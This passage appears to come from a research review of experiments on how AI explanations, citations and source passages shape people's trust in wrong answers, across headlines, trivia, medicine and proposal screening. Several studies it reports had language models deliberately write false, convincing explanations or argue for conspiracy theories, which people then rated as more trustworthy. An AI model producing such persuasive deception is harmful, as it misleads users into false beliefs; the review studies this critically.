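The wrong explanations in these experiments supported a model's own mistakes. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, instead had GPT-3 write false explanations on purpose. They showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE", while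 others also saw a reason for it.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the harm therefore came from the verdict, as in the film-question experiments, and the explanation added a little under half as much again. This is stronger evidence than Palod and colleagues' that explanations can make wrong answers more believable, because it compares the same wrong verdict with and without an explanation and comes from a much larger sample. The researchers picked the most coherent explanations and removed unsuitable ones, so the effect may be smaller for unselected model explanations.

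Danry and colleagues' finding that false explanations persuaded people more than honest ones is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't believe it much less when an honest AI agrees with them, but can believe it much more when a dishonest one disagrees. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. One of their sample trivia items is mislabeled, with "The black box in a plane is black" listed as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, listed as deceptive. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

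Some false explanations were easier to resist because their logic was faulty. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. In the medicine example, "the children's guideline allows this dose at age six" would be a valid reason for saying yes, even if it were made up. "Every pharmacy sells this medicine" might be true, but it would be an invalid reason.

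Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the false explanation was logically invalid (*p* = 0.02), a drop about as large as the increase from adding an explanation in the main comparison. One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient, heading and abstract indicate a decrease. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that contradictory explanations made some people less willing to accept wrong answers. However, faulty logic did not clearly protect people when the AI called a true headline false. People also can't detect an invented fact by logic alone, so a parent could reason perfectly and still accept the made-up sentence about the children's guideline.

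Reflective thinking and self-reported knowledge did not reliably protect people either. Participants who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not detectably harder to mislead. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a false explanation, although the researchers did not test their actual knowledge.

### Trust in misleading explanations

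Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether an explanation's framing affects trust in wrong answers by varying its reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answers and explanations, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with trust averaging 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They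 also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76.

The ratings were nearly equal partly because of how the researchers divided the data. People who recognised an error from their own knowledge would often have given that knowledge as their reason, which removes many detected errors from the cases based on the explanation. The researchers also discarded the explanations that an AI judge rated least trustworthy. Because every answer came with an explanation and participants only rated their trust, the experiment can't show how much the explanations added or whether anyone would have acted on the answers. It does show that people who had only the explanation to go on gave no sign of noticing which answers were wrong.

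In conversations, people may give higher ratings to an AI that misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and its arguments changed people's beliefs substantially in both cases. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

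Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments in favour. The conversations also went beyond explaining a single answer, so the ratings may partly reflect how the model behaved towards the user. Still, a company that judged its assistant by these ratings would have preferred the one that promoted conspiracy theories.

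### Wrong reasons for right answers

A wrong explanation can cause trouble even when the answer is right. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the parent not to give the six-year-old a tablet, but gives the wrong reason, that young children can't swallow tablets. The child is safe tonight, but next time the parent might crush a tablet into some yoghurt to make it easier to swallow.

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether errors of this kind persist when people no longer have the AI's help. In the study, 160 people identified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified 12 buildings with or without help from an AI whose answers were always correct, then 6 more on their own. Some also saw explanations by GPT-4o. A correct explanation described features of the right style, while an incorrect one named the right style but described features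 that didn't belong to it.

| Help with the first 12 buildings | Correct with that help | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and an incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Afterwards, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored about 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this difference significant, but only by a lenient standard (*p* = 0.085). People who had seen incorrect explanations also scored about 2 points lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers, a difference that could easily be chance, and 12 points higher than those who had had no AI. So they learned something from the correct answers despite the incorrect explanations. The scores are more consistent with people missing the benefit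 of a correct explanation than with incorrect explanations doing lasting damage.

What people wrote provides slightly stronger evidence of damage. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. The average score was 54.6% after incorrect explanations and 62.4% after answers alone (*p* = 0.046). Some people had apparently learned the wrong features, even though they could still name many of the buildings. Average trust in the AI was about the same with correct and incorrect explanations, at 48.8% and 47.1% of the maximum, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

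An assistant's wrong reason for a right answer matters most when users apply the reason to a new case. A parent who asks about every dose separately may never be harmed by it, but one who remembers the reason and stops asking could be.

### Explanations that point to evidence

Unlike most participants in these experiments, the 23 trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* had plenty of knowledge with which to judge the answer. They competed in teams over 24 matches. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems before giving a final answer. The independently built systems ranged in accuracy from 30% to 80%.

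With this help, the teams raised their accuracy from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where that could happen. When their own answer was wrong, players were 12% more likely to abandon it if the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question.

Other features of the explanations were less useful guides. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was right, and ratings of how coherent its reasoning was did so with 72%. The presence of quotations predicted with 70% accuracy which explanation the players chose, and simple word overlap did so with 63%. Only one feature, how firmly the explanation was grounded in evidence, was among both the six best predictors of correctness and the six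 best predictors of the players' choices.

These correlations don't prove that adding clues to an explanation would improve anyone's decisions. The better systems may have cited more clues, or clues may have been easier to cite on easier questions. Players also rarely named explanations as their reason for a decision. When the match videos were coded, explanations accounted for 4.4% of revised answers, while agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8%.

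Still, cited clues could plausibly help, because a player can compare a clue with the question in a few seconds and usually knows enough to tell whether it fits the answer.

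## Experiments with citations and source passages

A citation can make people trust an answer more because it looks researched, even if they never open the source. It can also let people check the answer, but this helps only those who open the source and compare the two. The parent in the medicine example might trust the dose more because the answer links to a national guideline, or might open the guideline and see on its first page that it covers only adults.

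Citations may raise trust just by being there, or because people use them to check the answer. Researchers can separate these two effects by giving people citations that link to unrelated pages. If only the presence of a citation matters, an unrelated link should raise trust about as much as a relevant one. If people use citations to check, an unrelated link should raise trust less, or even lower it.

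### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. The answers came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some got relevant citations, taken from the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got links chosen at random from those for other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages. The citations appeared as small numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

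Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Even the larger increase was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, perhaps because trust was already high. Answers to factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than other answers, so the kind of question mattered about as much as citations did.

Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. Trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which puts random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations. The paper never tests this last difference across all answers, and the standard errors of the other two comparisons (about 0.09 each) suggest that it could be due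 to chance. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

The difference between relevant and random citations is also puzzling, because participants hovered over a citation to check it for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. When they did look at a random citation, they still rated the answer 7.55 on average. That drop is too small, and affected too few answers, to explain an overall gap of 0.27 points. People who had looked at a random citation also did not trust the chatbot noticeably less in later questions. The people given random citations may have been a little less trusting to begin with.

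### Trust as not checking

Ding and colleagues base their predictions on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who doesn't trust a mechanic, for example, might stay and watch the repair. They predicted that people would trust an answer more if they could check it, but that those who actually checked would trust it less. Being able to check might reassure even people who never do.

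People who hovered over citations gave lower trust ratings. But participants chose when to check, so the comparison doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Baier's idea suggests. An irrelevant web address may also have put them off, or sceptical people may both check more and give lower ratings. To test whether checking lowers trust, researchers could require a random half of participants to open the citations.

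Hovering is also a poor measure of checking, because it shows only an address and can happen by accident. Among people who saw five citations, 59 of 101 hovered at least once, compared with 24 of 96 who saw one. The extra citations may have made people more curious, but they also made accidental hovering more likely.

If Baier's idea holds for citations, adding them could make people accept more wrong answers, as the earlier formula *b* = *b*₀(1 − *ke*) shows. Suppose a wrong answer without a citation convinces 60% of people, who have nothing to check. Adding a citation makes the answer look better researched, so it convinces 70% of those who don't check (*b*₀ = 0.7). If people check 10% of the time (*k* = 0.1) and 80% of checks reveal the error (*e* = 0.8), the answer now convinces about 64%. People would have to check about 18% of the time for the figure to return to 60%.

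Ding and colleagues did not record which answers were right, so we can't tell whether this happened in the experiment. If ChatGPT got most of the questions right, trusting it a little more did no harm.

### Broken links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment on 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, such as "how often do adults need vaccines". One group of 785 saw the answers with their links, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

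Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a very small effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is probably real, since a test that repeatedly reshuffled the assignment to groups gave *p* = 0.030. Links also made people slightly more willing to share an answer with a friend (0.12 points). The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology.

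For seven of the nine queries, the researchers also made a version of the answer with one bad link. The link was broken in five of these versions and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the links group saw some answers with a bad link and some without. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.01. Even the largest fall in that interval would cancel only about half of the increase that links produced.

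Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when the links are invalid or invented. However, they replaced only one link in each answer and left the others intact. They also kept the text the same, so the answer was just as accurate with a bad link. A broken link is a weak reason to doubt an answer, since pages often move or disappear. Their comparison is good evidence that people overlook or forgive one bad link, but it doesn't show how people respond when all the links are bad.

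Google's answers to the other two queries already contained mistakes, so they come closer to the problem of good-looking evidence for a wrong answer. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, the AI recommended increasing spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article on "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding links significantly increased trust in this answer, although the article's title exposed the mistake. In the answer about vaccines, the AI gave a much narrower age range for a booster than its source did, and links made no clear difference to trust. Two answers are too few to show a pattern, and the researchers had not planned to study these mistakes.

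Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made about 0.3 more clicks per page. Even if every extra click was on a link, they opened only about one link for every three answers. Participants whose first answer contained a bad link did not have detectably lower trust in that answer or in later ones.

A warning that people could see without clicking had a larger effect. Another group saw the answers without links but with some statements highlighted. Green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points compared with plain text. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Because participants rated each answer as a whole, the experiment can't show whether they distrusted the orange statements in particular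 or became warier of everything.

Both experiments took place between mid-March and early April 2024, when about a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used an AI search engine. Links may impress people less now that they are used to seeing them beside AI answers. Neither experiment measured reliance, so they don't show whether such small changes in trust affect what people do.

### Evidence on the same screen

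Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Four of its eight verdicts were wrong. Participants could click on two boxes in the same window to read the excerpts behind each verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

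One group of participants saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score. All three groups rated how useful the text they saw was, from 1 to 7. The d′ column in the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Text beside the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination (d′) | People who opened all the evidence | Usefulness, right / wrong |
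|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score repeated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% | 5.16 / 4.24 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% | 5.47 / 4.76 |
| Reasons for the certainty score | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% | 5.28 / 4.68 |
| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 0.99 | 64% | 5.30 / 4.56 |

Almost two-thirds of participants opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three never opened any. The kind of explanation made no clear difference to how often people used the AI's verdict (*p* = 0.164), or to how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants used wrong verdicts about half as often as right ones.

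People who saw an explanation opened less of the evidence, but they didn't use significantly more wrong verdicts. One reason may be that the explanations quoted the evidence, sometimes including the parts that contradicted the verdict. For example, the AI wrongly judged the claim about tea bags to be true, but its explanation of the certainty score quoted "Yes, but not all tea bags", which refutes the claim. The explanation of the verdict left those words out and quoted the next sentence, about "the vast majority of brands". The shortened quotation in the medicine example has the same fault, but here people could see the missing words with one click.

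Participants rated the text as less useful when the verdict was wrong (4.56) than when it was right (5.30). In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations without sources got almost the same rating for right and wrong answers. The largest drop, 0.92 points, was in the group that had no real explanation to rate. People in that group probably decided that the verdict was wrong and gave the text beside it a lower rating for that reason. The other groups may have done the same, so the difference between the two experiments doesn't necessarily mean that people judge explanations better when they have the evidence in front of them.

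Participants used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence often plainly contradicted them. For example, the AI judged false the claim that Lagan Valley is among the least wooded parts of Northern Ireland, but one of its own excerpts described the claim as "backed by evidence".

### Why people opened this evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources were links to other websites, and most people never opened one. Ease of access is an obvious explanation for the difference from Warren and colleagues' experiment, where participants could see a short excerpt with one click, without leaving the page or searching a long article for the relevant sentence.

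Warren and colleagues suggest two other reasons, but neither is very convincing. The explanations referred to the evidence, which may have encouraged people to open it, but the group without explanations opened the most. Fact-checking may also have seemed more serious than answering general questions, but the researchers note that people in an earlier study about health clicked on only about 7% of links.

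The instructions may have mattered more. Participants were told to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and to decide whether they could rely on the AI. After each claim, they also had to say what information they had used, with "evidence" as one of the options. Answering that question probably reminded them to look at the evidence for the next claim, a reminder that ordinary chatbot users don't get.

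The task also made wrong verdicts easier to reject, because participants could choose to do more research without saying that the AI was wrong and without any penalty. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants had to pick one of two answers, so rejecting the AI's answer meant choosing the other. The share of wrong verdicts that people used (35.7%) therefore can't be compared directly with the much higher acceptance of wrong answers in that study.

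Warren and colleagues also told participants to assume that all the evidence was "reasonably reliable" and to disregard what they already knew, so participants mainly had to judge whether the evidence supported the verdict. The instruction would have been bad advice for the parent reading a mistaken blog. Assuming reliability was questionable even in the experiment, because both excerpts about tea bags came from companies advertising their own plastic-free tea bags.

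The researchers left out the names of the sources, but participants still tried to judge how reliable the sources were from the format, the language and especially the statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing showed whether the sources were respectable. Even when people open the evidence, they may treat parts of it as signs of quality.

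People who trusted the system more said they used the evidence less often (*r* = −0.29), which is consistent with the link between trust and less checking in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Participants in both studies chose what to read, so it is unclear whether trust reduced checking or checking reduced trust.

The main limitation is that every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can compare explanations but can't measure how much the evidence itself helped. To measure that, researchers would need to show the same claims and verdicts to three groups, one with excerpts on the screen, one with links and one with neither.

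### Notes that identify the weaker answer

In *Trust Me on This*, crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one of higher quality than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with notes about sources or coverage and chose again. They chose the higher-quality answer in 84 of 300 cases without the notes and in 165 with them.

The notes were always accurate and made it clear which answer was weaker. Participants read that one kind of weak answer "has no traceable origin" and that no specific document supported it. They read that another kind covered only one aspect of the topic and might miss important points. The better answers came with a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note that they covered several aspects. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to accurate warnings, but not that they can find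 a fault by reading the sources.

For two of the three kinds of note, the comparison is also partly circular, because the model had written the weaker answer from memory, without any documents, and the note told participants so. Whether an answer had sources did not determine whether it was true, so participants who chose the better answer did not necessarily choose the true one. A note about sources would not have helped the parent, whose assistant had quoted a real guideline.

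The design may also have exaggerated the effect. Asking people the same question again after showing them a criticism of one answer suggests to them that they should change their mind. And six of the 21 participants supplied 180 of the 300 judgements, because they completed every set of questions.

Even with such direct notes, participants did not choose the better answer in 135 cases. Their comments show that many preferred answers that were clearer or gave more practical advice. They also cared about sources for some questions but not others. One person liked an answer because its "quoted sources look authoritative", while others saw no need for sources on matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

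### Lower trust without more editing

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced researchers make better use of detailed evidence. The participants, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words: a summary of four papers about exploring Mars, and a defence of one of those papers against possible criticism. They could question an AI model about the papers while they worked.

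For one text, participants used an ordinary interface in which they could click a sentence in the AI's answer to see the matching passage. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits each answer into claims and looks for matching claims in the papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. Both interfaces gave sources, so the experiment compares two levels of detail and can't show the effect of giving sources compared with giving none.

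The researchers measured reliance by how much of the original text participants kept:

$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{\text{number of words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}.$$

The count excludes common words such as "the" and changes in word endings. Reliance is 1 if a participant changes nothing and 0.75 if they replace 75 of the remaining 300 words.

Participants trusted the AI less when PaperTrail showed them a detailed comparison of its claims with the papers. Average trust was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface (*p* = 0.015). But participants kept about as much of the AI's text, with reliance at 0.75 and 0.73 respectively (*p* = 0.313).

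Time pressure is a likely reason. The researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, which is very little for four technical papers of 11 to 16 pages. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one called the system "excruciatingly slow". Another wrote that they depended on the AI more because they had so little time. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' terms, checking took more effort than it seemed to be worth.

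Some of the drop in trust may reflect annoyance with PaperTrail's interface rather than doubt about the claims, even though the questionnaire asked specifically about the AI model. Participants rated PaperTrail as significantly harder to use, and people who found an interface harder to use also tended to trust the AI less (*r* was about 0.74 with both interfaces).

The measure of reliance is also flawed because it treats correcting a false claim and changing the style of a true one as the same kind of edit. Keeping a sentence is sensible if it is right, but the researchers did not score the texts' accuracy before or after editing. Participants may also have kept sentences because they expected PaperTrail to warn them about any serious errors. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. It shows that lower trust need not lead to more editing, but it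 does not show that people left more mistakes in the text than they should have.

### Passages compared with explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared source passages with an AI's explanation. Participants checked answers that an AI had apparently extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To help them check, each person got either the full article, three paragraphs from it, or a language model's explanation.

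One article described an attempt to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse, by giving predators other food. The correct answer was that this cut the share of nests lost to predators from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35% and sightings of predators fell by 70%. Both sound like real findings, so participants had to compare them with the article.

Paragraphs and explanations both made checking faster than the full article did. Participants judged the answers about as accurately with the paragraphs as with the full text. With the explanations, they accepted more answers and missed more errors. They also trusted the AI more than its performance justified, and some preliminary evidence suggested that this problem was worse for complex answers.

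The way Irons and colleagues produced the material helps to explain the difference. They found the paragraphs with a standard search method that looks for words from the question and answer. This method can return irrelevant paragraphs, but it can't write new ones to defend a mistake. If the answer is that predator sightings fell by 70% and no paragraph mentions this, a reader has some reason to doubt it. They instructed the language model, however, to justify each answer, even when the answer was wrong. Paragraphs should therefore have a lower *b*, the chance that the support for a wrong answer looks convincing, than the model's justifications.

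Instructing the model to defend answers makes the comparison somewhat unfair to explanations, because a product could ask the model to assess an answer instead. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead of defending it. Irons and colleagues kept those explanations in the experiment, which probably made explanations less harmful overall than if the model had always followed its instructions.

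An answer counted as correct in this experiment if it matched the article. As with Warren and colleagues' "reasonably reliable" evidence, participants didn't have to judge whether the source was right. The results are therefore good evidence that passages help people check what a source contains, but they don't show that passages help people recognise an unreliable source.

Irons and colleagues recommend passages for simple checks but suggest that the full text may be better for complex ones. In the medicine example, a search for "standard dose" and "one tablet" would probably find the sentence that the assistant quoted. But it could easily miss the opening page, which limits the guideline to adults without mentioning tablets or doses. The parent would then see a genuine passage that appeared to confirm the answer, and would need the full text to learn that the guideline didn't apply to a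 six-year-old.

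## Studies of doctors and other professionals

A pharmacist who saw the assistant's advice about the six-year-old would probably recognise that the dose was for an adult without opening the guideline. In the earlier formula, *b* = *b*₀(1 − *ke*), professional knowledge should raise *e*, the chance that a check exposes the fault. But professionals often have many cases and little time, which may lower *k*, the share of explanations they check.

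### Heat maps and example images for chest X-rays

Before language models, explanations in medical AI usually marked part of an image. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

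Participants saw an AI model's predictions for six of the cases. For three of these, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, which might predict pneumonia simply because the patient was at least 80. About half the participants also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray led to each prediction. Without AI, participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

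| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard ones raised it. Without heat maps, the AI would therefore make these clinicians less accurate overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions had this kind of bias.

The heat maps should have revealed the bias, because some marked irrelevant areas, such as bone in a prediction of pneumonia, and participants could see the X-ray. Yet the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped slightly or not at all, but nothing suggests that they did serious harm.

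*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., *Radiology*, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. The 220 participants, all radiologists or doctors in internal or emergency medicine, read chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI. One group saw the relevant area marked on the patient's own X-ray, and the other saw an example X-ray from a different patient with the suggested condition.

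When the advice was right, doctors reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with marked areas and 26.1% with example images, so about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation. Given these results, marked areas lead to more correct diagnoses overall if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have done better with the advice alone.

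Doctors also accepted or rejected advice faster when it came with a marked area, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues use this speed as a measure of what they call simple trust. Doctors' ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation, so a questionnaire would not have shown the change in behaviour, as in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment.

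### Written explanations of skin diagnoses

In an experiment led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar conditions.

For laypeople, the explanations strengthened the effect of the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a correct diagnosis with an explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. A wrong diagnosis lowered their accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with an explanation. If these are percentage points, the wrong answer accounted for more than two-thirds of the 21.1-point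 drop and the explanation for the rest. Danry and colleagues found a similar split between answer and explanation with false headlines.

Laypeople trusted both correct and incorrect explanations, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Vague explanations may be more convincing because they are harder to contradict. Anyone can check whether a mole has a blue-black patch at its lower edge, but almost any mole could have "irregular features".

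The physicians were much harder to mislead than the laypeople. According to MIT's account, wrong AI assistance did not mislead physicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* more cautiously reports that the effect weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. Both groups had the same photograph, but the physicians knew what the condition should look like and could check an explanation against the photograph.

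Physicians who resist bad explanations may still not benefit from good ones. Their accuracy rose by 25.8% when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7% when they also saw an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that explanations made physicians less accurate, but it doesn't suggest that they improved diagnoses either. These figures also combine right and wrong predictions. An explanation that made physicians more suspicious of every prediction could protect them from the wrong ones and still lower their overall accuracy.

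The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. That could be valuable in a clinic, where a family doctor who is unsure about a mole can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when an image had unusual features or unrelated objects. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's explanation has a better chance of catching its errors on such images, because the explanation has not yet drawn the doctor's attention elsewhere.

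### Reasoning that helped radiologists

Radiologists seem to have gained more from written explanations in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), published in npj Digital Medicine. The experiment tested whether the format of a language model's explanation affects doctors' diagnoses. Radiologists reviewed cases with images, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

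In the 2025 preprint of the study, the step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, with accuracy 12.2% higher than without AI and 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone. The list of alternatives was less useful, which is surprising because doctors are trained to compare possible diagnoses, and a list should discourage them from settling on one too early. Perhaps this is because doctors can check the reasoning against the image one step at a time, while a list leaves them with most of the work.

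This is good evidence that written reasons can help specialists. It resembles the LSAT result, in which students did best with the AI's own explanations. But overreliance can increase even when overall performance improves.

The skin and radiology experiments differ in the doctors' training as well as in the material. Radiologists specialize in reading images, whereas primary care physicians see skin conditions among many other problems. A radiologist can quickly confirm a reasoning step that a generalist might only find plausible.

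### Reviewers of innovation proposals

Many professional decisions have no photograph or test result that settles them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such decision, the first-round screening in a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 people to pass or reject proposals from a set of 48 real submissions to its 2024 health equity challenge. Each participant worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

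The researchers counted 72 of the 228 participants as experts. These were MIT Solve's staff, judges and affiliates. The other 156 were 113 American business undergraduates and 43 people from a programme for low-income students and recent graduates. Press coverage wrongly describes all 228 as experienced evaluators.

Three of the five criteria participants applied were fairly factual: whether the project had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and used technology. The other two required more judgement: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The table shows how often participants made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. The figures for people without AI show how often participants would have made that decision anyway.

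| GPT-4's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The recommendation had a large effect in every row, but the rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where it raised agreement by another 11.5 percentage points (*p* = 0.006). This fits the idea that explanations persuade people most when they are hard to check. A participant can search the application for a prototype, but can't look up whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time.

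The time limit made checking even harder. Participants had the whole application on the screen, but they had only two and a half minutes on a timer for each decision. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words on each of the five criteria, and reading those roughly 1,000 words alone would take around four minutes at an ordinary speed.

The researchers found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how strongly the AI influenced rejections. When GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, the rationale mainly influenced the non-experts. The experts had worked with MIT Solve but did not necessarily know much about health technology. In a separate summary, MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows Whitepaper* reports that AI assistance helped novice reviewers most and brought them closer to experienced ones.

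### Whether the reviewers accepted more wrong advice

Agreeing with GPT-4 was a mistake only if its recommendation was wrong, and the question of which proposals deserve to advance has no simple right answer. GPT-4's cutoff between pass and reject was partly arbitrary. A proposal needed at least 75% on every criterion to pass, a threshold the researchers set so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the proposals. It rejected 28 of the 48.

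In an early supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues used outside judges' ratings to measure the quality of participants' decisions. People who saw only the AI's recommendation chose better proposals than people who also saw a rationale and people who had no AI. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than people without it, but that adding the rationale brought no further improvement.

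The 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, according to Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Participants who saw a rationale rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. They also advanced fewer that the panel would have rejected, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary that puts the panel at four people. Neither account gives the two error rates, so it is unclear how many more good proposals participants rejected, or how many fewer weak ones they advanced, because of the rationales.

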